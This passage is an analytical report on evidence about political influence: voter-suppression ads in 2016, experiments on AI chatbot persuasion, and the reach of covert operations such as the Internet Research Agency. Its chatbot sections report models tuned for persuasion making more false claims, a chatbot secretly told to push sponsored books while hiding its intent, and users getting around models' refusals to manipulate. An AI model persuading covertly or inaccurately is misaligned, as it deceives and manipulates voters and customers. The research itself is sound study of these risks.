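Allcott and colleagues studied only the last weeks of a contest in which most people had already chosen a side. Advertising may work better earlier, or in elections that get less news coverage. In a companion experiment, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, people deactivated their accounts for six weeks. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

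### Advertisements that discouraged voting

Before the 2016 election, the Internet Research Agency ran a Facebook advertisement in the name of a Black American group. It told readers to boycott the election, saying that no candidate represented Black people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) examines how such advertisements affected turnout.

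For six weeks before the election, about 13,500 Americans ran software that recorded the advertisements they saw, and 10,441 of them completed a survey. Two companies then linked the participants to state voting records. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate whether someone had voted when the records were inconclusive.

The participants received 59,771 advertisements that the researchers classed as voter suppression. Some called for a boycott of the election or misled people about voting. Others promoted third-party candidates or showed a candidate's likely supporters attacks on that candidate. Ordinary campaigns also do both of these, so the category is broader than its name suggests. None of the sponsors had filed reports with the Federal Election Commission or the tax authorities.

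Russia can't have paid for most of the 59,771 advertisements. If each was one showing to one participant, the same rate among all American adults would mean more than a billion showings. Aggarwal and colleagues put Russia's spending on Facebook advertisements in 2016 at $150,000. To buy a billion showings with that, Russia would have had to pay about 15 cents per thousand, around a hundredth of what Ali and colleagues paid for their political advertisements in 2019.

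The sponsors concentrated on non-white people in closely contested states. According to Barncard, in *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, these users received four times as many of the advertisements as their white neighbours, and nearly ten times as many as white people in mostly white counties of uncompetitive states.

Because of this targeting, the people who saw the advertisements differed from those who didn't, so Kim and colleagues used entropy balancing to make the two groups comparable. This method gives some members of the unexposed group more weight than others until the group resembles the exposed one. Suppose 60% of exposed people are non-white, compared with 30% of unexposed people. Among the unexposed, 60% of non-white people and 72% of white people vote, so overall turnout is 68.4%. If turnout in the exposed group is 63%, the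 advertisements appear to have reduced it by 5.4 points. After reweighting, the unexposed group is also 60% non-white, and its turnout is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 72 = 64.8%. The gap is now 1.8 points, and the other 3.6 points came from the difference in racial make-up.

The researchers reweighted the unexposed group to match the exposed group on 35 characteristics, including race, income, education, party, candidate preference and past voting. Turnout was 65.89% in the exposed group and 67.75% in the reweighted unexposed group, a gap of 1.86 points. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3.2 points.

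Balancing can't correct for things the researchers did not measure. Advertisers choose whom to target, and Facebook's delivery algorithm then selects among those people according to who is likely to respond, even though, as Kim and colleagues point out, people don't choose to see an advertisement. People disgusted with both candidates are a likely target for advertisements urging a boycott, and may already intend to stay at home. Suppose 20% of the exposed group and 10% of the unexposed group felt this way, and that such people were 19 points less likely to vote. That would produce a turnout gap of 1.9 points even if the advertisements had no effect.

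The researchers tested for hidden differences between the groups by comparing their turnout in 2012, and found little sign of a spurious effect. This is good evidence against long-standing differences, but the test would not detect disillusionment that began in 2016. Black turnout fell by about 7 percentage points from 2012 to 2016, when Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, according to the Census Bureau. The survey asked about candidate preferences, which should capture some disillusionment, but perhaps not all. A separate analysis suggested that an unmeasured factor would have to be implausibly strong to explain the result.

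The result also depends on the comparison group. People who saw voter-suppression advertisements voted at a lower rate than the group of all people who did not see them. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared them only with people who had seen other political advertisements, or only with people who had seen no political advertisements. This makes the finding less certain but doesn't refute it, because smaller comparison groups give less precise estimates.

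The most striking difference was among non-white people in counties where minorities are the majority, in states with a close presidential race. Turnout in this group was 17.3 points lower among those who saw the advertisements than among those who did not. News reports have also used a figure of 14.2 points, but this compares the exposed members of the group with unexposed white people in mostly white counties of uncompetitive states. That figure therefore includes differences in turnout unrelated to advertising, and only the 17.3-point gap might measure the advertisements' effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates for some subgroups are imprecise.

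### The figure of 4.7 million lost votes

In a brief for journalists, Kim and colleagues wrote that the advertisements reduced turnout by an average of 1.9% "across the population, equivalent to 4.7 million fewer votes". The United States had about 250 million adults in 2016, and 1.86% of that is 4.65 million, so reaching the published figure requires treating every adult in the country as if they had seen the advertisements.

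But the 1.86 points is the estimated effect on people who did see them. The number of lost votes should be:

lost votes = 0.0186 × number of adults exposed

About 2.3 million votes would be lost if half of all adults saw at least one such advertisement, and 465,000 if a tenth did. These figures also have to exclude non-citizens and others who can't vote.

The paper compares the 4.7 million with Hillary Clinton's lead over Trump in the national vote, which it gives as 2%, or 4.9 million votes. Her actual lead was about 2.9 million. The 4.9 million seems to come from the same mistake, because 2% of all adults is about 5 million.

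A smaller national total could still have mattered, because Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 1 percentage point each and the advertisements were concentrated in states like these. To work out whether the advertisements changed the result, one would need to know how many people in each state saw them and how those people would have voted without them.

### Do the studies conflict?

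| Study | Advertisements | Estimated effect on turnout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | One campaign against Trump, 2020 | −0.06 points | −0.30 to +0.17 |
| Allcott and colleagues (Facebook) | All political advertisements, 2020 | −0.9 points | −3.2 to +1.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | Voter suppression, 2016 | −1.86 points | −3.2 to −0.5 |

The results of Allcott and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues are statistically compatible, because Allcott's 2020 experiment was too small to rule out the 1.86-point fall in official turnout that Kim estimated. The advertisements in the 2020 experiment also came mainly from a party trying to raise money from its own supporters, so it provides little evidence about messages that discourage voting. Kim took part in both studies.

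Aggarwal and colleagues' average result clearly rules out a 1.86-point fall in turnout, but Acronym was not trying to lower everyone's turnout. The fairest comparison is with the Trump leaners, because showing them advertisements attacking Trump would fit one of Kim and colleagues' four types of voter suppression. Their turnout fell by 0.3 points, or about 0.5 points among those Facebook matched. Allowing for chance, the effect on the matched group could have been anywhere from a 1.5-point fall to a 0.5-point rise. These results are compatible with the lower part of Kim and colleagues' range, but the effect is small for hundreds of advertisements per person.

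An average can also hide a large effect on a small group. If turnout falls by 17.3 points in a group that makes up 3% of the people in a study, the average falls by only 0.5 points, which most experiments would not detect. Neither 2020 experiment found a different effect on turnout among Black or Hispanic voters, but they didn't test boycott messages or specifically examine minority-majority counties.

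The 2016 advertisements may therefore have kept some people from voting, even though the 2020 advertisements had little effect on average. The 2020 experiments are better evidence of cause and effect because they used random assignment. Kim and colleagues have better evidence of who saw the suppression advertisements than of their effect. A modest effect is plausible, but a 17-point effect would be extraordinary for a few advertisements. Chance or unmeasured differences between people who saw the advertisements and people who didn't probably account for much of it.

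### Are voters easy to manipulate?

In *Big if true*, Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) criticise what they call the "manipulable voter" model, in which trivial and irrelevant things can greatly change what voters think and do. One such study reported that single women were 20 points more likely to support Obama when they were ovulating. Another reported that a small picture of an American flag on a survey made people more favourable to Republicans up to eight months later.

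The main objection is that these effects are far too large to be believable. In large field experiments, efforts to raise turnout usually raise it by between zero and 4 percentage points, and no technique consistently does better. Many of the surprising studies were also small, and researchers could analyse the data in many ways. Journals prefer statistically significant results, so the published effects are likely to be exaggerated. The claims also undermine one another, because if flags, hormones and shark attacks each had large effects that varied with the circumstances, they would constantly interfere with each other, and nobody could get a stable result by studying one alone.

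Gelman and colleagues' main example is a 2011 paper by Christopher Bryan and others. It reported that asking people how important it was to "be a voter", instead of "to vote", raised turnout by 11 percentage points in one experiment and 14 in another. One of these experiments had only 88 participants. Even if 90% of them voted, an experiment that size could reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more.

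In 2016 Alan Gerber and colleagues tested the wording in a large field experiment and found approximately no effect. Bryan and colleagues objected that the elections were uncompetitive, so being a voter would have meant less to people. Gerber's team repeated the test in closer races and again found no effect. Bryan's team replied that some of those races were still uncompetitive and that an unusual choice of statistical controls had hidden a large effect. In 2020 Gerber's team published a third experiment, in still closer races and with the plan registered in advance, which also found no effect. Bryan's objections were reasonable at first, but an effect that did not appear in three large experiments is not a dependable way to change an election.

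The best objection to Gelman and colleagues' argument is that it applies to irrelevant influences, while political advertisements are usually about the choice itself. A message that gives Black voters a reason to boycott an election, or tells people the wrong date, doesn't work by subliminal suggestion. Gelman and colleagues accept that people respond to the content and framing of political arguments, and that striking messages can occasionally raise turnout by more than 4 points. Their range also comes from efforts to get people to vote, and it may be easier to discourage them from voting. The range is still a useful check on the 17.3-point figure, which is more than four times its upper limit.

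Governments can frighten people out of voting. In August 2022 Florida's governor announced the arrest of 20 people with felony convictions for voting illegally in 2020. Local officials had let them register, and some said they had believed they were eligible. News outlets showed footage of the arrests. *Policing the Polls* (Morris, Puello and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in turnout among formerly imprisoned Floridians with changes among other voters. It estimates that the arrests substantially reduced voting among the formerly imprisoned in 2022, and that the effect lasted into 2024. A covert advertiser could circulate such footage or false reports of new arrests, which would give people who are unsure whether they may vote good reason to stay at home.

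## Can a conversation with an AI change minds more than an advertisement?

A chatbot can respond to whatever a person says, including objections, for as long as they keep talking, whereas an advertisement gives everyone the same message. In experiments that pay people to take part, recent chatbots change more minds than campaign videos do. Outside such experiments, only about one in a hundred of the people a campaign contacts will talk to its chatbot, so advertising is probably still the cheaper way to win votes.

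### Chatbots against campaign videos

The most direct comparison is in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le, who ran two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants chatted with one of four AI models, which argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that public colleges charge state residents. Others watched either a 30-to-60-second campaign video or an unrelated one. On a second issue, the chatbot argued against raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

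| Issue | Effect of chatbot | Effect of campaign video |
|---|---|---|
| Support for lower tuition fees | 0.203 | 0.135 |
| Opposition to a $15 minimum wage | 0.136 | 0.059 |

The researchers counted anyone who expressed support for the chatbot's position as 1 and everyone else as 0, so an effect of 0.203 means that support was 20.3 percentage points higher among people who had chatted than among those who saw the unrelated video. Support was 6.8 points higher among people who had chatted than among those who saw the campaign video.

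The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a fault in the survey replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead used an estimate of the video's effect, 9.7 points, from an earlier experiment they had helped to run. They then reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones, which reduced the estimate to 5.9 points. The chatbot beat the adjusted estimate by 7.7 points and the unadjusted one by 3.9.

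People also spent much more time with the chatbot. The median chat lasted seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words. Chats of the same length took about nine minutes in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). A longer video might have done better. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his undocumented students raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 points, and so did a chatbot.

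In another experiment, Chen and colleagues found that even ordinary short campaign advertisements did as well as the chatbot. Newer chatbots have done better than advertisements, perhaps because the models are better, or perhaps because they write more. The older chatbots wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical chat, less than half as many as the newer ones.

### Preferences for candidates

People have firmer views on presidential candidates than on tuition fees. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, that tested whether chatbots could change people's views on candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The conversations moved people about 2 to 3 points towards the model's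 candidate on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was larger when the model discussed policies than when it discussed the candidate's personality.

The effect was also larger among people who had opposed the candidate. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That comparison is indirect because the advertisements were tested in other experiments with other participants. A 3.9-point shift on a preference scale also doesn't mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote, since someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 on support for Harris will still vote for Trump.

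Lin's team found larger effects in experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people had made up their minds. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so these results are weak evidence about covert persuasion.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

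*The levers of political persuasion* reports the largest experiments on this question. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, changed attitudes by 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written. The difference for the larger GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation in smaller experiments, possibly because of the issues they chose or the instructions they gave the model.

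The researchers then varied the models in several ways. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then shape how it replies with further training, called post-training. Users can also give the model written instructions, called a prompt.

| Change | Gain, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 | 8.6 |
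| Post-training for persuasion, open-source models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Hackenburg's team estimated that post-training increased a chatbot's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. The post-training method that worked used a second AI model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Training a model only to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

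The models knew people's initial attitudes and their reasons for them, and in some versions also nine facts about their background and politics. Using this personal information produced a small but fairly certain gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.6 points. None of the methods of using it added more than 1 point. Earlier experiments on tailored messages were too small to detect a gain of this size.

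The persuasive versions all made many factual claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when the researchers asked it for facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of attitude change. Prompts based on psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, sometimes did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

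### Why the same prompt gave different results

Chen, Kalla and Le used the same information prompt in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* and found no overall benefit over a plain instruction to persuade. On immigration, the effect was 19.6 points with the information prompt and 21.0 with the plain instruction. On the minimum wage, it was 13.9 with the information prompt and 13.3 with the plain instruction.

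These averages hide large differences between models. In their second experiment, the information prompt reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better with it. Hackenburg's 2025 experiments included neither model, so the most likely explanation is that the prompt suits some models and not others. With only a plain instruction, GPT-5 often suggested specific actions, such as calling a state representative, and attitudes changed more in chats with more of these suggestions. The information prompt may have led GPT-5 to rely less on a strategy that worked better, but the evidence is only a correlation, and a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people it has already convinced.

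In the same analysis, the use of numbers and named sources was unrelated to attitude change, which seems to contradict the importance of factual claims. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that compared how well AI models and people persuaded participants by text, gives stronger evidence that the amount of material matters. The AI beat random members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had picked the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

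When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers then made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a debater, roughly 50 words every minute and a half instead of 294 words almost instantly, and its lead disappeared. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, but the AI also wrote less of everything else, so the test can't show whether the lead had come from the facts or the amount of text. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, compared with 6 or 7 for how much they enjoyed the chat or felt understood, which suggests that the information mattered.

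The rules also put the humans at a disadvantage, because they had to write every message during the conversation and, unlike real campaign workers, could not paste in prepared text.

The AI's advantage extended to behaviour. In a final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and an AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. In the earlier petition experiments, general information about the issue had been the weakest strategy for getting signatures, so the kind of information probably matters when the goal is to get people to act.

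### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models' claims in the 2025 experiments were true. They used an AI model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and a sample of its ratings was similar to those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o received the information prompt, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

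The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would change attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with it. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for an average version.

False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from the 2025 experiments as a whole, in which inaccurate claims had no detectable link to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

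Accuracy doesn't seem to help much either, because people rarely notice when claims are inaccurate. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

Errors can also favour one side. Lin's team told its models to stick to facts, but Vargiu and Nai report that those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country tested. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods without meaning to.

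### How long the effects last

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), British policies | One month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration chatbot | Five weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, three-minute immigration video | Five weeks | 56% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), British policies | Five to ten months | 14% |

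The figures use different scales and cover different issues, so only the two from Chen and colleagues are directly comparable. In their experiment, the effects of the chatbot and the video faded at the same rate. If that is also true of newer chatbots, the 6.8-point lead on immigration, measured immediately, would be less than 4 points five weeks later.

By the longest follow-up, in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children, four and a half months after the first. Some attitude change did last for months, which is evidence that participants had not simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that relied on one conversation would need to hold that conversation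 close to election day.

### Getting voters to talk

All these participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas a campaign has to find people who will discuss politics with a machine. Chen and colleagues tried to recruit such people through advertisements on Meta's platforms. One advertisement offered $1 for chatting with a bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

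American campaigns have since begun to use chatbots in text messages. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and offered them a virtual assistant. Just over 10,000 replied, again about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor's easy win doesn't show that the chatbot helped. If one conversation in twenty lastingly changed a voter's mind, the chatbot would have won about 500 votes.

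A partner at Vector Political, another firm in this business, gave more optimistic figures in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. He said that 5–10% of people respond and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm's 2.5 million messages had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or around 1%, which is consistent with his figures if the firm counts only the longer exchanges as conversations.

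People who do reply may also be harder to persuade than participants in a study. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT's corrections of misconceptions about economics were less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased. People will often suspect bias in a chatbot that openly promotes a candidate.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

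Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertising. The calculation is simple:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached / share of those people persuaded

A conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on how the researchers recruited people. They assumed that conversations would persuade 5% of participants, which was the effect on views of the tuition policy after five weeks. At $2.39 per conversation, persuading one person would cost about $48 (2.39 / 0.05).

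The advertisement had the same effect in their survey, and showing it to someone costs about 5 cents. But viewers at home may ignore a video that people in a survey have to watch. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain outside the survey. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the 1% figure, which gives 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01), or $100 per persuaded voter. At the median, the cost would be about $7. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect.

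The chatbot therefore looks cheaper only because of the 1% assumption. If the advertisement keeps more than about 2% of its survey effect, the advertisement is cheaper. It is reasonable to discount the advertisement's survey effect more than the chatbot's, because a person who types replies is paying attention. But Chen and colleagues noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than their survey participants did, so the chatbot's effect should fall somewhat too.

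The 1% figure may still be realistic for elections. It implies 0.5 persuaded voters per 1,000 showings, close to the 0.44 net votes in the field experiments that Allcott and colleagues compared. But those experiments measured votes, and chatbots also have less effect on votes than on views about tuition fees. Lin's results suggest a change of about 1 point in candidate preference after a month. If that meant one extra vote per 100 conversations, each extra vote would cost about $240 to $370 through a chatbot, more than twice as much as through advertising.

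The share of people who accept an invitation to chat matters even more. Suppose an invitation costs 5 cents, running the chatbot costs another 5 cents per conversation, and 5% of those who talk to it change their minds. If a is the share who accept:

cost per persuaded voter = (0.05 / a + 0.05) / 0.05 = 1 / a + 1 dollars

| Share who accept | Cost per persuaded voter | Voters persuaded per million invited |
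|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $201 | 250 |
| 1% | $101 | 500 |
| 5% | $21 | 2,500 |
| 10% | $11 | 5,000 |
| 20% | $6 | 10,000 |

At the 1% acceptance rate that campaigns have achieved so far, a chatbot costs $101, about as much as the advertisement does on the most pessimistic assumption. About 16% would have to accept for the chatbot to match the $7 advertisement. Making the chatbot 50% more effective would reduce the $101 cost to $67, while doubling the acceptance rate would reduce it to $51.

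### Which models persuade best?

Claude models were the most persuasive in both of Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed support by 18.7 points and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. Experiments with people take months, and companies release new models faster than that, so developers also use automated tests. In these tests, another AI often plays the person the model has to persuade or judges its arguments.

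Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine such tests on the same 15 models. Seven models came first in at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two and last in another. Among the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average correlation between model rankings was only 0.25.

Part of the reason is that some models refuse to manipulate people, and the tests count a refusal as a failure. A low score can therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability, and the model may be very persuasive once a user gets around them. Tests with people can also mislead. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for assessing its o1 model mainly by asking people how persuasive its messages seemed, instead of measuring changes in attitude.

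### Informing voters or misleading them

If chatbots persuade by giving people information, they could also leave voters better informed. In Ash, Galletta and Opocher's *BallotBot*, Californians answered questions about the 2024 ballot measures using either a chatbot based on the state's official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide. Those with the chatbot did better on in-depth questions. In Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, a similar experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, people rated an AI voter guide as accurate and unbiased. These ratings are weaker evidence, since people are poor at noticing a chatbot's errors.

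A chatbot should also be compared with what people would otherwise read or hear, and much political advertising is selective or misleading. Some models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did, but others were far less accurate.

A chatbot can use the same method to mislead. It can produce dozens of claims in a few minutes, faster than anyone can check them, and even true claims can mislead if they leave out the other side. The 2025 experiments showed that a small open-source model can be trained to be very persuasive, so safeguards at the large AI companies offer limited protection.

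Campaigns and covert operators still can't easily do this at scale, mainly because so few people accept an invitation to chat. The companies that run popular chatbots don't have this problem, because their users start the conversation themselves. Stanford cites surveys in which 10–15% of Americans say they use chatbots to learn about elections.

In one shopping experiment, a chatbot that people asked for advice influenced their choices much more than prominent placement in search results did. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% did. Labelling the books as sponsored made no clear difference. When the researchers told the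 chatbot to hide its intention, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and only about 15% noticed any bias.

A chatbot may not be able to steer voters as easily as book buyers, because most people have no prior loyalty to a book they haven't read. Velez and colleagues' chatbot, which covertly tried to persuade its users, barely changed their views on basic income in eight weeks, but they had come for help with other tasks. A voter who asks a chatbot about an obscure ballot measure is more like the book buyers.

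## How large are covert operations, and whom do they reach?

A covert operation can have thousands of accounts and almost no audience. The best evidence comes from the Internet Research Agency (IRA), because researchers could compare the posts in people's feeds with how those people voted. Most Twitter users had few or no IRA posts in their feeds, and the posts went mainly to committed Republicans. Later operations have also struggled to find real readers, except when influencers, broadcasters or politicians passed the material on.

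### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

According to the US indictment of February 2018, the IRA employed hundreds of people, and more than 80 of them were working on its American project by July 2016. Its monthly budget had passed $1.25 million by September 2016, though that money also paid for operations aimed at Russians and at other countries. Facebook found 470 IRA accounts, which had published about 80,000 posts, and Twitter found 3,814 accounts.

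The companies' audience figures measured different things. Facebook reported that 126 million people could have seen an IRA post over two years. Twitter reported 288 million views in ten weeks, and one person could account for hundreds of those. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimated the Twitter audience in people instead of views. It found that 63% of the American users studied had at least one IRA post in their feeds in the eight months before the election, which would be about 32 million people nationally.

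The 1,496 users had answered surveys in April and October 2016 and reported their votes after the election. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion tweets posted by the accounts these people followed and looked for accounts that Twitter had since identified as foreign operations. Russian tweets appeared in the users' feeds about 680,000 times, but 1% of the users, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of these appearances, and 10% accounted for 98%. The other 90% averaged about ten Russian tweets each in their feeds over eight months.

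Even those ten may have gone unread, because the accounts that a typical participant followed posted more than 3,000 tweets a day. The researchers could not tell which tweets anybody looked at. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained 4 IRA tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

Few people followed the Russian trolls. By election day, 75–80% of the troll tweets that appeared in users' feeds were retweets by ordinary accounts those users followed. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Nearly all of these Republicans would have voted for Donald Trump anyway.

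Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian tweets in their feeds changed more between the surveys. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. For nearly all the attitude measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is loose, because televised issue advertisements had an effect of only about 0.01 in a field experiment they cite. The IRA's tweets could have had as large an effect as those advertisements without the study detecting it.

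The result for votes is more informative. The estimated effect on Trump's vote among Twitter users was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If the true effect was at the top of the interval, and every changed vote was a switch from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the tweets increased Trump's margin among all voters by about 0.3 points (0.78 × 0.21 × 2). Clinton would have needed all three of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to win, and she lost Wisconsin by 0.77 points. The tweets are therefore very unlikely to have decided the election, unless they were much more common or more effective in those states.

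Exposure to the tweets was not random, so hidden differences between users could still distort the result. The most obvious difference is that people who followed pro-Trump accounts were probably already moving towards Trump, which would exaggerate the IRA's effect. A bigger limitation is that the committed Republicans in the IRA's audience had little room to move further towards him. The study is therefore good evidence of how the tweets affected the audience the IRA had, but much weaker evidence of how they would have affected undecided voters.

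Christopher Bail and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020. They followed 1,239 Twitter users for a month in late 2017 and found that interacting with IRA accounts had no substantial effect on six political attitudes and behaviours. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* reports that Bail's team thought this might be because the IRA mostly reached people who were already polarised. It also cites an unpublished study in which people's tweeting changed after IRA bots contacted them, but this is only a correlation. Bail's team could not assess effects in 2016, and Twitter had already removed many of the Russian accounts when their study began.

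Neither study covered Facebook or Instagram, where the IRA ran its advertisements urging Black Americans to boycott the election. The studies also could not measure the effect of the hacked Democratic emails or the publicity that followed. Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to distrust the election result.

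### How many operations are there?

Nobody has a complete count of covert operations. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, counts incidents. An incident is a single action, such as releasing a fake video and using a set of accounts to spread it, so one operation can produce dozens. The EEAS attributed 35% of the incidents it detected in 2025, mostly to Russia and the rest to China. It could not attribute the other 65%, though it saw signs that they were coordinated with Russian or Chinese networks. Ukraine was the target of 112 incidents, France of 107 and Moldova of 94.

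Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist at Princeton, counts campaigns in which a government poses as a local voice, at home or abroad. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), a summary of his talk, reports that these campaigns peaked in 2018. By 2023, only Russia and China were starting new ones. Most other governments had given up covert online campaigns abroad, though many still ran them at home.

The EEAS says attacks are becoming more frequent, which seems to contradict Shapiro. But both can be right, because a few long-running operations can produce more incidents each year while fewer governments start new ones. Neither count properly covers private firms that work for whoever pays them.

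Other organisations count false claims or accounts. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had recorded 400 false claims about the war in Ukraine by December 2025 (Maitland and Lee, 2025, *400 and Counting*). In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Only about 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy. X did not say what the rest were doing (Zhang, 2026, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*).

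| What is counted | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents worldwide in 2025 | 540 | EEAS |
| Websites and social media channels involved in them | 10,500 | EEAS |
| False claims about the war in Ukraine, to December 2025 | 400 | Maitland and Lee |
| Accounts in one suspected Chinese network, August 2026 | About 200,000 | Nitzberg |

Every count also depends on where investigators look. The EEAS found 88% of its material on X, which it says is partly because fake accounts are easy to create there and partly because most other large platforms restrict access to their data. An operation that ran mainly in private Facebook groups would hardly appear in its figures. The EEAS also concentrates on Russia and China and does not monitor every region or language, so it would be unlikely to find a network like the one that Stanford researchers and the analysis company Graphika exposed in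 2022, which had well over 100 accounts and links to the Pentagon. According to Lawfare, that network spread rumours in Central Asia and the Middle East, including a claim that Iran was returning the bodies of Afghan refugees with organs missing.

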